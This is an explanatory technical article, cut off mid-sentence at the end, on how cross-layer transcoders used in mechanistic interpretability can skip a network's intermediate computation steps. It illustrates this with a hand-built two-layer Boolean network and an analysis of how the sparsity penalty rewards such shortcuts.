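# How cross-layer transcoder features skip the intermediate steps of a network's computation

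## What a cross-layer transcoder is and how it can skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a tool for studying how a language model arrives at its output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can follow. Researchers train a CLT to imitate part of an existing network using many units, only a few of which are active at any moment, and then trace the network's computation through those units. The idea comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) reported preliminary experiments with CLTs, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built a complete method on them.

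A CLT unit that detects something at an early layer can contribute directly to the output of every later layer. This makes descriptions of the network much shorter, but it also lets a CLT produce in one step a result that the network reaches in several. The description then leaves out steps the network takes.

### Neurons, features and transcoders

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps for each token position a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer of the network changes this vector twice. Attention goes first and brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) follows. It works on each position separately, passes the vector through a bank of simple nonlinear units called neurons, and adds the result to the stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski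 and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this second change as

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

where $x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}$ is the stream after the attention of layer $l$ and $x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)}$ is the stream that enters the next layer. Since each layer adds its output to what is already there, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have written. A late layer can therefore read what an early one left behind.

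Individual neurons are hard to use as units for describing what an MLP layer does, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Sparse autoencoders, an earlier remedy, break the vector at one point in the network into a small number of readable components called features. These features help explain what a vector contains, but they help less with how an MLP layer turned one set of features into another, because each feature is a mixture of very many neurons and every neuron has its own nonlinearity.

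A transcoder gets round the neurons by standing in for the whole MLP layer. It takes the same input, aims at the same output, and has a much wider middle in which most units are at zero for any given token:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP layer, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the $b$ terms are constant offsets. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, its encoder vector, determines what it detects. Its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder vector, is added to the output in proportion to its activation. At a single token position, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Transcoder features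 seem about as easy to interpret as sparse-autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 sparse-autoencoder features without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse-autoencoder features.

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) are a set of such transcoders, one for each MLP layer. Each PLT feature reads at one layer and writes only to that layer's output.

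### Many decoders for one encoder

A CLT keeps the encoder of a PLT and multiplies the decoders. For a network with $L$ layers, Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature activations at layer $\ell$ as

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

and reconstruct the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

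The vector $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ holds the encoder vectors of that layer's features, and $a^{\ell}$ holds those features' activations. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the decoder vectors that features from layer $\ell'$ use to write to layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the CLT's estimate of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$. The sum runs over all layers up to and including $\ell$. In a PLT, it would have only one term, $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell}\, a^{\ell}$.

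In a three-layer network, a layer-1 feature has decoder vectors for layers 1, 2 and 3, a layer-2 feature has them for layers 2 and 3, and a layer-3 feature has one for layer 3 only. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), which applies the method to image models, calls this arrangement a triangular decoder and treats ordinary transcoders as the special case in which information stays within one layer. The number of decoder matrices grows quickly with depth. Anthropic's 18-layer research model has 17 MLP layers, so its CLT needs 153 decoder matrices where PLTs need 17. Some features contribute mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between.

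Training fits all layers at once by minimizing the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on feature activity that favours explanations with few active features. So the CLT has to match each MLP layer's output, which is a stronger demand than matching the network's final answer. But the objective contains no term for where the real MLP layer got its information.

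A feature's activation depends only on $x^{\ell}$, the stream at the layer where its encoder sits. The CLT computes this activation once and uses it to scale all of the feature's decoder vectors. If a layer-1 feature writes to layer 15, what it writes there depends only on the stream at layer 1, and layers 2 to 14 cannot change it.

### The replacement model and the graph

Replacing the real MLP outputs with the reconstructions gives a replacement model, which otherwise runs like the original network. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. Its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

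Half is too few for explaining individual outputs, and reconstruction errors can build up from layer to layer. The researchers therefore construct a local replacement model for each prompt they want to explain. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction at every layer and token position. These corrections guarantee that the local model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

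An attribution graph is a map of this local model for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likeliest output tokens, and the error nodes, which stand for the corrections just described. Error nodes have arrows going out and none coming in, so any path that reaches one stops there unexplained. The weight of the arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

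$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the two features are encoded, and $J_{\ell \to t}$ carries a vector written at layer $\ell$ forward to the target, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The sum collects everything the source writes between its own layer and the target's. A single arrow therefore leaves the source's encoding layer, even if most of its weight comes from a decoder vector aimed ten layers higher, and the finished graph does not show which decoder carried it. This matters for any count of how much each layer contributes: a result that the CLT delivers to layer 15 goes on the account of layer 1 if the feature reads there.

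Full graphs can have millions of arrows. The researchers prune them to the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, which usually removes about nine nodes in ten.

### Why Anthropic let features write across layers

PLTs are simpler and need far fewer decoder parameters for the same number of features. The argument for the cross-layer design starts from the observation that the same feature recurs in successive layers. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features are present in the residual stream, slightly later MLP layers combine them into a third, and all three then persist. A separate dictionary of features for each layer would represent this with 13 nodes, and most of the arrows between them would mean only that a feature causes itself one layer later. An ideal cross-layer dictionary would need three nodes. It would drop the arrows from a feature to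 itself and keep those from the two original features to their combination.

In many models, the length of the residual-stream vector grows exponentially with depth, and each layer divides by that length before reading the vector, so older information fades unless later layers write it again. Ameisen and colleagues saw this growth in their own 18-layer model and note that a CLT can represent all the rewriting with one feature, whereas PLTs have a feature for it in many layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also argues for CLTs on the grounds that a layer-local transcoder tends to learn the same feature again at each layer, which fills the graph with copies.

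The CLT shortens the path for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with Denmark. The PLT graph contains a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, these all collapse into features at layer 1. For capital-analogy prompts like this one, the average path from tokens to output is 2.3 arrows long with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

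Traces through shorter chains are also less likely to be interrupted. If the dictionary lacks one feature in a long chain of amplification, the trace stops at an error node and the earlier steps can't be followed. In the CLT graph for a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, 61% of the path strength between tokens and output ran through features without touching an error node, compared with 37% in the PLT graph. The share of each node's direct input that came from features and tokens was almost the same, at 80% for the CLT and 78% for the PLT. This is roughly what one would expect if the CLT's advantage came from having fewer links where a trace can stop.

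Ameisen and colleagues point out a possible drawback in the Copenhagen example. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through successive layers. The CLT graph has none of these interactions. If they also occur in the network, the CLT is what Ameisen and colleagues call "mechanistically unfaithful" here. The researchers leave open whether the interactions do occur there, because the PLT graph is also a graph of a replacement model and may contain structure that the network lacks.

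A replacement model is mechanistically faithful if it produces its output in the same way as the original model. The test is whether the two respond alike when disturbed. In the 18-layer model, they agreed fairly well one layer after a disturbance, with the resulting changes having a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences compounded over further layers. PLTs had broadly the same cosine similarities and a lower error after one layer, though in the largest dictionaries that error grew slightly faster over later layers. These averages do not show that PLTs are more faithful overall. They also cannot show whether particular CLT features skip steps, because they pool disturbances of every kind.

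### One feature, two kinds of computation

Merging copies does no harm if they really are parts of one computation. The clearest case is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers build one feature by adding their contributions, with no intermediate result passing between them. Lindsey and colleagues observe that two successive layers of a transformer are almost parallel branches, since both read from and add to the same stream, except that the later layer can also read what the earlier one wrote. A network with more layers than its computation has steps can therefore use layers in parallel. For example, a single MLP layer might compute a large number of logical ANDs. If its neurons were spread randomly over ten layers, with inputs and outputs kept in separate parts of the stream, the network would still compute the same ANDs in one step, although no single layer would contain the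 whole computation.

How common this is in trained networks remains uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues found many features whose presence rises gradually over several layers, which fits the hypothesis. But they caution that one layer could just as well produce the feature outright and the next layer amplify it.

A multi-step circuit makes real use of the link between layers. One layer computes an intermediate feature B from A, and a later layer reads B and turns it into a different feature, C. The difference from cross-layer superposition looks like this:

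```
CROSS-LAYER SUPERPOSITION
  network:   A --(layer 1)--> part of B
             A --(layer 2)--> rest of B
  one CLT    reads A at layer 1; writes part of B to layer 1
  feature:   and the rest of B to layer 2

MULTI-STEP CIRCUIT
  network:   A --(layer 1)--> B --(layer 2)--> C
  one CLT    reads A at layer 1; writes B to layer 1
  feature:   and C to layer 2
```

The CLT feature has the same form in both halves of the diagram, with one encoder vector that detects A and two decoder vectors. It represents the superposed computation correctly, because layer 2 does use A as its input there. For the multi-step circuit, it represents A as producing C directly and omits the step from B to C. B may still appear in the graph as an output of the same feature, but no arrow leads from it to C.

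A feature's decoder vectors give a useful but weak hint about whether the feature merely persists or a later layer has made something new. They should point in similar directions in the first case and in different ones in the second. But in a crosscoder, a relative of the CLT that Lindsey and colleagues trained on the residual stream of every layer, most features' directions drifted substantially with depth even where the feature stayed strong. The deciding test is a causal one, removing B from what layer 2 reads. A network with the multi-step circuit then loses C, but the CLT feature keeps writing C because it read its input at layer 1, before the removal.

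The CLT can get C right without B because B is a function of A. On undisturbed text, the information layer 2 needs from B is already in the stream at layer 1, so an early feature can predict the late output and the squared error at layer 2 can fall to zero. The error node for that layer is then empty, and the graph doesn't show that B was skipped. However, a CLT feature reads only one token position, so it can't account for information that attention brings to that position later, unless something already there happens to predict it.

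A second limit is how much one feature can detect, which Ameisen and colleagues show with addition. A feature responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so if it fires for 1+4 and for 2+3, it must also fire for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4. So no single feature that reads the two numbers directly can represent "the sum is 5". Several features together can, if each detects one combination of inputs and they all write the same result. This can turn a multi-step computation into a lookup table, but it requires more features at the early layer.

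Such substitutions are also possible in PLTs, since A usually remains in the stream at layer 2 and a layer-2 feature could detect it in place of B. But a PLT has to account for layer 2's output with features that are active at layer 2, so its graph must include at least one node at that layer, while a CLT's graph can have none there.

Anthropic researchers have recognized this problem. Lindsey and colleagues warned at the outset that attributing a late effect directly to an early feature probably gives a different causal story from the network's own. Ameisen and colleagues advise against strengthening a CLT feature by simply adding its decoder vectors at every layer during a run, because the activity it reconstructs at layer 2 may have caused the activity it reconstructs at layer 3, and the effect would then be counted twice. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* also allows for this in its description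 of CLTs, where a feature continues to influence later layers "possibly after being transformed by the model's intermediate computations". When such a transformation has occurred, one node represents both the original feature and the result of transforming it.

A shortcut feature is a CLT feature that writes a result directly into a late layer when the network itself reaches that result through intermediate features. The term applies to particular writes more than to whole features, since the feature in the diagram represents layer 1 correctly and takes the shortcut only at layer 2. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, claims that CLTs learn such features in practice. Its main example is a small Boolean network with a known circuit.

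## A two-step Boolean network that the transcoder represents as one step

We can tell whether a CLT has skipped a step only if we know which steps the network takes, and nobody fully knows this for a trained language model. The main experiment in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* therefore uses a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand.

### The network and its two steps

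The network computes the Boolean function

$$(a \;\text{XOR}\; b)\;\text{AND}\;(c \;\text{XOR}\; d)$$

from four inputs, each of which is +1 (true) or −1 (false). XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so $a$ XOR $b$ means that $a$ and $b$ differ. The whole function is TRUE when both pairs differ, which happens for 4 of the 16 possible inputs.

There are two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. The researchers number the layers from 0, so layers 0 and 1 here correspond to layers 1 and 2 in the earlier diagram of a multi-step circuit. Layer 0 has four neurons:

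$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The difference $a-b$ is 2 if $a$ is true and $b$ is false, 0 if they are equal, and −2 if $a$ is false and $b$ is true. Subtracting 1 leaves a positive number only in the first case, so $e$ is 1 when $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and 0 otherwise. The neuron $f$ is 1 only when $a$ is false and $b$ is true, so $e+f$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 when they are equal. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$.

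Layer 1 has a single neuron:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The sum $e+f+g+h$ counts how many of the two XORs are true. After subtracting 1, something positive remains only if the count is two. Here is the computation for one TRUE input and one FALSE input:

| Input $(a,b,c,d)$ | $e$ | $f$ | $g$ | $h$ | $e+f+g+h-1$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (TRUE) |
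| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (FALSE) |

In the first row, both pairs differ, so $e$ and $h$ are both 1 and the layer-1 neuron fires. In the second row, $c$ equals $d$. Layer 0 still detects that $a$ and $b$ differ, but one true XOR is not enough to activate the layer-1 neuron.

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream. The stream begins with $a$ to $d$, layer 0 adds $e$ to $h$, and layer 1 adds $i$. In the earlier diagram, the four inputs correspond to A, the four intermediate values to B, and $i$ to C. The four inputs are still in the stream when layer 1 reads it, but the layer-1 neuron has no weight on them, so it depends entirely on what layer 0 wrote.

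### What the transcoder learned

The researchers recorded the inputs and outputs of both MLP layers for all 16 combinations of the four inputs, and trained a JumpReLU CLT on them using the method of Ameisen and colleagues. They gave it 32 features per layer and standardised the activations so that errors in the two layers would count equally. The layer-0 features read the four inputs, and the layer-1 features read the stream after layer 0, which also contains $e$ to $h$.

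The architecture of this CLT allowed it to represent the network correctly. Its layer-0 features could have produced $e$ to $h$ and written nothing to layer 1, and a layer-1 feature could have copied the neuron that computes $i$.

Training produced a different solution. The researchers tried several strengths of the sparsity penalty, and reconstruction remained perfect even when only about two features were active on average across both layers. With a strong enough penalty and enough features, all the active features were in layer 0 for each of the 16 inputs. The CLT still reproduced layer 1's output exactly, because layer-0 features have decoder vectors that write to layer 1.

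The researchers then read the solution from the weights of one such CLT. Only 8 of its 32 layer-0 features ever fired, and together they worked as a lookup table. Four of them corresponded to the four TRUE inputs, and each set both the intermediate values and the final result. For example, the feature for (1, −1, −1, 1) set $e$ and $h$ in the output of layer 0 and $i$ in the output of layer 1. The other four each detected a case in which one of the XORs was false and cancelled the intermediate values for that pair of inputs.

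Exactly one feature was active on each TRUE input, and two or three were active on each FALSE input. The TRUE features had positive weights on $i$, and the other four had negative weights. A FALSE input can partly activate a TRUE feature because it can share three of its four values with a TRUE input. But each FALSE input also activated at least one feature with a negative weight, so the contributions to $i$ cancelled.

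The table has a separate entry for each TRUE input because of the limit on what one feature can detect, which the earlier addition example illustrated. The TRUE inputs (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) add up to (2, −2, 0, 0). The FALSE inputs (1, −1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1) have the same total, so a feature that fires for both TRUE inputs must also fire for at least one of the FALSE ones. Every pair of TRUE inputs has the same total as some pair of FALSE inputs, so a feature reading $a$ to $d$ can fire for at most one TRUE input without also firing for a FALSE one.

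Four entries of that kind would be enough for $i$ alone. But the CLT also had to reproduce $e$ to $h$, which carry information even when the result is FALSE. In the second row of the table above, for example, $e$ is 1 although the result is FALSE. The other four features cover these cases.

An attribution graph of this CLT for a TRUE input would have a single feature between the inputs and the result, and no error node to indicate that anything was missing.

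### The per-layer transcoders on the same network

The researchers trained PLTs on the same network, and these also reconstructed both layers perfectly. Their layer-1 encoder put nonzero weights only on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and it became active only on the four TRUE inputs, just as the real layer-1 neuron does. The PLTs therefore recovered the second step that the CLT had left out.

The architecture is part of the reason, because a PLT needs a feature at layer 1 to produce $i$. But that feature did not have to read $e$ to $h$. Four layer-1 features could instead have detected the four TRUE inputs directly from $a$ to $d$. Together they would have been just as sparse on average, since four features that are each active on 1 input in 16 have the same total activity as one feature active on 4 in 16. The PLTs were faithful in this experiment, but neither their architecture nor the number of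 active features guaranteed it.

### Cutting the handoff between the layers

Both transcoders reconstruct perfectly, so we cannot distinguish them by their fit to the data, but we can with an intervention. Removing the layer-1 neuron would prove little, because nothing would then write $i$, whether layer 1 had been using $e$ to $h$ or the original inputs. The CLT's features also attribute the writing of $i$ to layer 1, but they get the source of the information wrong.

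The informative test is to leave the neuron in place and cut the connection between the layers, so that layer 1 no longer receives what layer 0 computed. In most networks this would be difficult, because many features share the same directions. Here $e$ to $h$ have directions of their own, and one can set them to zero in the input of layer 1 without touching anything else. The neuron then computes

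$$i = \text{ReLU}(0+0+0+0-1) = 0$$

for every input, including the four TRUE ones. The network has lost the ability to recognise a TRUE case, even though $a$ to $d$ are all still in the stream.

The CLT implies the opposite, since its layer-0 features read $a$ to $d$ before the cut and continue to write $i$ after it. Someone who relied on the CLT would conclude that layer 1 does not need layer 0's output and expect the network to keep working. The PLTs match the network here because their layer-1 encoder has no weight on $a$ to $d$. With $e$ to $h$ at zero, it responds as it does when both XORs are false and stays inactive.

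The cut also rules out cross-layer superposition, which would have survived it. The researchers count the change of direction between the two layers' outputs as further evidence of a multi-step circuit. This change shows that layer 1 is not just amplifying $e$ to $h$. But layer 1 could still have computed something new from the original inputs, and only the cut rules that out.

### Does it matter if one layer would have been enough?

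The function is simple enough for a single MLP layer to compute. If a one-layer solution exists and the CLT has found one, it is fair to ask what is wrong with it. The following four neurons, for example, would do the work of the whole network:

$$\begin{aligned} i = {} & \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) \\ & + \text{ReLU}(-a+b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(-a+b-c+d-3) \end{aligned}$$

Each neuron compares the input with one TRUE case. A full match gives 4 − 3 = 1, and any other input gives a negative number, which ReLU sets to zero.

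Lange, one of the researchers, replied that a one-layer CLT can reconstruct the outputs perfectly but can't be faithful, because the real circuit has two separate steps. He argued that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and that perfect reconstruction alone doesn't do this. He compared this to two models that can both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. A correct description of how the first model multiplies would be wrong for the second.

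His reply becomes more concrete if one imagines a second network that keeps layer 0 as it is but puts the four neurons above into layer 1. This network also writes $e$ to $h$, but never uses them. On all 16 inputs, its residual stream and its MLP outputs are identical to those of the original network. They differ only when something disturbs the connection between the layers:

| | $i$ on a TRUE input | $i$ after the cut |
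|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 0 |
| PLTs | 1 | 0 |
| CLT | 1 | 1 |
| Second network | 1 | 1 |

The CLT is a good description of the second network. Researchers trained it on the first.

Transcoder training uses only the recorded inputs and outputs of the MLP layers, which are the same for both networks. PLTs trained on the second network could therefore arrive at the same solution, with a layer-1 feature that reads $e$ to $h$. In that case, the PLTs would be wrong and the CLT would be right. Recordings of undisturbed activity are not enough to distinguish the two mechanisms, so which one a transcoder represents depends on its architecture and training objective. The experiment shows that a CLT can favour the shallow account when the deep one is true, but not that PLTs can identify the true account.

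The transcoder's lookup table gives the right output for all 16 inputs, but it is an unfaithful account of the network, so it makes a wrong prediction when someone intervenes on $e$ to $h$. It may also differ from the network on inputs other than +1 and −1. The table is adequate for a researcher who only wants to know which of the 16 inputs give TRUE, but that researcher doesn't need a transcoder, because the network already gives the answer.

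### How this differs from an earlier failure in a single layer

CLTs are not the only transcoders that can replace a computation with a table. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, found a case with one layer, in a note that he describes as very preliminary. His network computes the absolute value of each coordinate of a vector, using two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

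An ordinary transcoder trained on random vectors recovered almost exactly these neurons. Olah then replaced 5% of the training data with copies of a single vector, which had a 1 in each of its first three coordinates and 0 in the rest. The transcoder now developed a feature that detected this vector and wrote the complete output for it. The features that would normally have handled the three coordinates shifted so that they no longer fired on it. The transcoder had memorised this vector, although the network itself does not treat it specially.

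Memorising had an advantage because it needed only one active feature, while the ordinary solution needed three. Olah found that memorising features formed only when there was both repetition in the training data and pressure towards sparsity, and that the product of the two determined how strongly the features formed.

Both conditions hold in the Boolean experiment, the first to an extreme degree. There are only 16 possible inputs, so every input is repeated, and each makes up about 6% of the data if all occur equally often. Given Olah's result, we would expect a lookup table.

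Olah argued that an ordinary transcoder can differ only so much from the network's mechanism, because it replaces one step at a time and must produce the true residual stream after a single nonlinearity of its own. He compared this to two sorting algorithms, which are probably the same if they must have the same contents in memory after every step. The CLT in the Boolean experiment also matches the network after every layer, but it computes the output of layer 1 from the input of layer 0, so one of its nonlinearities replaces two in the network. It resembles a sorting program that computes each state of the memory from the original unsorted list rather than from the previous state, and so can match every state without following the same procedure.

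### How far the result carries

Because the researchers know the circuit, the experiment shows that a CLT trained in the usual way can reconstruct every layer perfectly and still omit a real step. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in language models, and several features of the set-up made the shortcut easy.

The most important of these is the size of the problem. The CLT had 32 features in layer 0 for 16 possible inputs, or two for each input. It used only eight, but no language-model transcoder has nearly that many features relative to its possible inputs. Tables of this kind also grow quickly. For an AND of ten XORs, a table with one entry per TRUE case would need 1,024 entries, while a stepwise network of the same design would need 21 neurons. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible with more inputs, which would push a CLT towards representing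 the intermediate steps. But this push would not be equally strong for every computation. Natural text repeats some phrases very often, and if Olah's finding carries over to larger models, a CLT could most easily use a table for those phrases.

The network also has only one token position and no attention. All four inputs are in the same vector from the start. In a language model, the corresponding information would often be spread across different words, and attention might not bring it together until a later layer. The toy network therefore represents only multi-step computations whose inputs are already at one position.

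Setting the weights by hand gave the researchers a known circuit with a handoff that was easy to cut, but it also meant that the network was untrained. A trained network might mix the two mechanisms, with a late layer using both the intermediate result and the original inputs. Cutting the handoff would then weaken the final output without eliminating it, and a CLT feature that wrote the answer directly would match part of the network's computation.

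## Why the sparsity penalty favours features that write to many layers

According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the CLT in the Boolean experiment skipped the second step because of the sparsity penalty, which rises very little when an early feature writes to extra layers. Reconstruction error can't explain the skip, since a stepwise solution would also have fitted the data perfectly.

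### The cost of an extra decoder vector

Ameisen and colleagues train their CLTs to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \big\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c \cdot \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty for every feature $i$ at every layer $\ell$, where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the feature's activation and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the vector formed by joining all of the feature's decoder vectors end to end. The double bars mean the length (or norm) of that vector. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The tanh function is nearly linear for small inputs and flattens out just below 1 for large ones, and $c$ determines how soon a feature reaches the flat part.

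The formula includes the decoder length because, if the penalty depended on activation alone, halving a feature's activation and doubling its decoder vectors would halve its penalty without changing its output. The product of activation and decoder length measures how much the feature writes, so this rescaling doesn't change it.

Leaving tanh aside for the moment, suppose a feature has $N$ decoder vectors, each of length $w$. The joined vector then has length

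$$\sqrt{w^2 + w^2 + \dots + w^2} = \sqrt{N}\,w$$

whereas $N$ separate features that each write one such vector, with the same activation, cost $N w$ in total. In Anthropic's 18-layer model, a feature that wrote equally to all 17 MLP layers would cost about 4.1 times as much as a feature that wrote to one. Seventeen single-layer features would cost 17 times as much.

Adding a small decoder vector increases the penalty even less. If a feature has one decoder vector of length 1 and gains a second of length 0.1, the joined length goes from 1 to about 1.005. A feature can therefore begin writing to a later layer during training with almost no increase in the penalty, and the penalty barely pushes weak decoder vectors back toward zero.

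This reduction in the penalty is useful when a feature merely persists, as with the chain of Copenhagen features that the CLT merged into features at layer 1. But the joined length depends only on the lengths of the decoder vectors, not on their directions. A shortcut feature that writes B to layer 1 and C to layer 2 therefore gets the same penalty as a merged feature that writes B to both, provided that the vectors are equally long.

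### The costs in the Boolean network

The toy network is small enough to add up these penalties by hand. The following illustration uses the raw values of $e$ to $i$, whereas the researchers trained their CLT on standardised values, so the figures and the number of features in the best solution differ from theirs. It treats all 16 inputs as equally frequent and still leaves out tanh.

The stepwise solution has five features, one for each neuron. The features for $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ are each active on 4 of the 16 inputs, so together they average one active feature per input. The feature for $i$ is also active on 4 inputs, which raises the average to 1.25. Every feature writes a vector of length 1 when it is active, so the sparsity penalty weighted by length is also 1.25.

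A lookup table in layer 0 can produce $e$ to $h$ with fewer active features. On the four inputs where both XORs are false, every output is zero and no feature has to be active. Each of the other 12 inputs gets a feature that detects this one pattern. Eight of these patterns have one true XOR, so their features write one intermediate value. The remaining four are the TRUE inputs, and their features write two. This table has 0.75 active features on average, and a layer-1 feature for $i$ brings the total to 1. Since a vector with two entries of 1 has length $\sqrt{2}$, the weighted cost is

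$$\tfrac{8}{16}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{4}{16}\cdot\sqrt{2} + \tfrac{4}{16}\cdot 1 \approx 1.10$$

The four TRUE features can also write $i$ themselves, which makes the layer-1 feature unnecessary. They now write three values each, and the cost falls to

$$\tfrac{8}{16}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{4}{16}\cdot\sqrt{3} \approx 0.93$$

| Solution | Active features per input | Cost weighted by length |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, one feature per neuron | 1.25 | 1.25 |
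| 12-pattern table in layer 0, layer-1 feature for $i$ | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 12-pattern table that also writes $i$ | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The drop from 1.25 to 1.10 comes from merging features that are active together in the same layer, which PLTs can do too, and which Olah's transcoder did when it memorised a repeated vector. Only the drop from 1.10 to 0.93 requires a CLT. A separate layer-1 feature for $i$ adds 0.25 to the penalty, but having the TRUE features write $i$ along with everything else adds only 0.25 × (√3 − √2), or about 0.08.

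Skipping a step lowers the sparsity penalty only when a feature that is active anyway can write the result. Suppose the CLT kept the four stepwise features for $e$ to $h$ and added four TRUE-pattern features to layer 0 that wrote only $i$. It would skip the second step, but its sparsity penalty would be 1.25, the same as the stepwise solution's. The trained CLT avoided the extra penalty because each of its TRUE features wrote both the intermediate values and the result.

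### What tanh does to the comparison

With tanh included, a strongly active feature adds close to 1 to the penalty however much it writes, so the penalty approaches a count of active features. For example, if the number inside tanh is 2, the feature adds 0.964. A second decoder vector of the same length raises the number to 2√2, or about 2.83, and the feature's contribution to 0.993. The extra write adds about 0.03 to the penalty, while a new feature of equal strength would add 0.96, more than thirty times as much.

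This difference also favours imperfect shortcuts. A new feature improves the training objective only if each activation reduces the squared error by more than about $0.96\lambda$, while the extra decoder vector needs to reduce it by only $0.03\lambda$. An early feature can therefore produce a small, predictable part of a late layer's output even where a dedicated late feature would not reduce the error enough to offset its penalty. We should expect many shortcuts to be partial, with early features producing the part they can predict and late features producing the rest.

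A lower $\lambda$ weakens all of these incentives. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025) gives a separate reason to choose one, in a report on work by five research groups, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues measured the replacement score, the share of path strength from tokens to output that avoids error nodes. For a graph of a given size, they got the best results by training a CLT with roughly five to ten times more active features than they wanted in the end, then pruning the graph. They did not test whether this also preserves intermediate steps, but the arithmetic suggests that it would help.

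### TopK and the competition between layers

Some CLTs use TopK instead of a sparsity penalty. TopK ranks the features for each token, keeps a fixed number of them active and sets the rest to zero. Decoder vectors then incur no penalty, and the incentive to leave a late layer without active features depends on whether another layer can have more active features instead.

If each layer has its own quota of active features, the sparsity penalty doesn't favour features that write to many layers. When an early feature takes over layer 30's work, no other layer can use the place this frees in layer 30, so there is no saving. In the Boolean network, with one active feature allowed per layer, the 12-pattern table works equally well with or without a layer-1 feature for $i$. Shortcuts are still possible, because early features can write to late layers without any extra penalty.

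Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, pool the quota across layers instead. They trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight language model with 36 layers, and allowed 360 active features per token in the whole model, choosing the highest-ranked regardless of layer. When an early feature replaces a late one, another feature can now use the freed place. On a TRUE input to the Boolean network, the stepwise solution needs three active features, the table with a layer-1 feature needs two and the full shortcut needs one, so only the full shortcut would fit a pooled quota of one.

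The ranking can add a further advantage for features that write widely. Zhuo and colleagues score feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ by

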